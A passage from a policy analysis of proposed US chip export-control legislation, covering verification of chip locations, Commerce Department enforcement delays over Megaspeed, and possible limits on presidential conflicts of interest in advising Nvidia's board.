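The bill's effectiveness would depend largely on which method Commerce chose. Inspectors can be fooled. In one recent case, alleged smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Signed statements would be even less reliable if anyone could make them, but the June version accepts them only from companies that keep secure control of the chips, so Nvidia could not have vouched for machines that Megaspeed was running.

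None of these methods would have flagged the $2 billion of overseas chips that customers in China appear to have used remotely, because the chips were at their documented locations. McCormick's language might have, depending on how strictly Commerce enforced it. Commerce has also written new rules on remote access that particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

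A larger problem is that Commerce already suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and didn't put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The Chip Security Act would give the department better information but still let it decide how to respond. Howard Lutnick, whom many of the bill's supporters accuse of stalling, would write the rules, choose the method and be able to waive it. Commerce would certainly have found it harder to delay acting on proof that thousands of chips were in Shanghai than on a suspicion about boxes. But the June version requires the secretary to tell Congress about waivers, not about chips that fail their checks. Adding that duty would be a small change, and it would let lawmakers learn of similar cases without waiting for a newspaper to report them.

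### A president's advice to a board

The three bills regulate chips and machines, so they would not have affected the board's decision to reinstate Huang. Trump could have made the same call to the directors with all three in force.

To address the reinstatement itself, Congress could extend the criminal conflict-of-interest law to presidents. That would answer Robert Garcia's complaint about presidents who hold shares in the companies they advise, though Trump would surely veto it and a court might find it unconstitutional. A more modest law could require any official who assures a company that an executive is not a security risk to put the assurance in writing, name the agencies consulted and send a copy to the intelligence committees. It would have given Warren and her colleagues most of the answers they asked for on 24 November.
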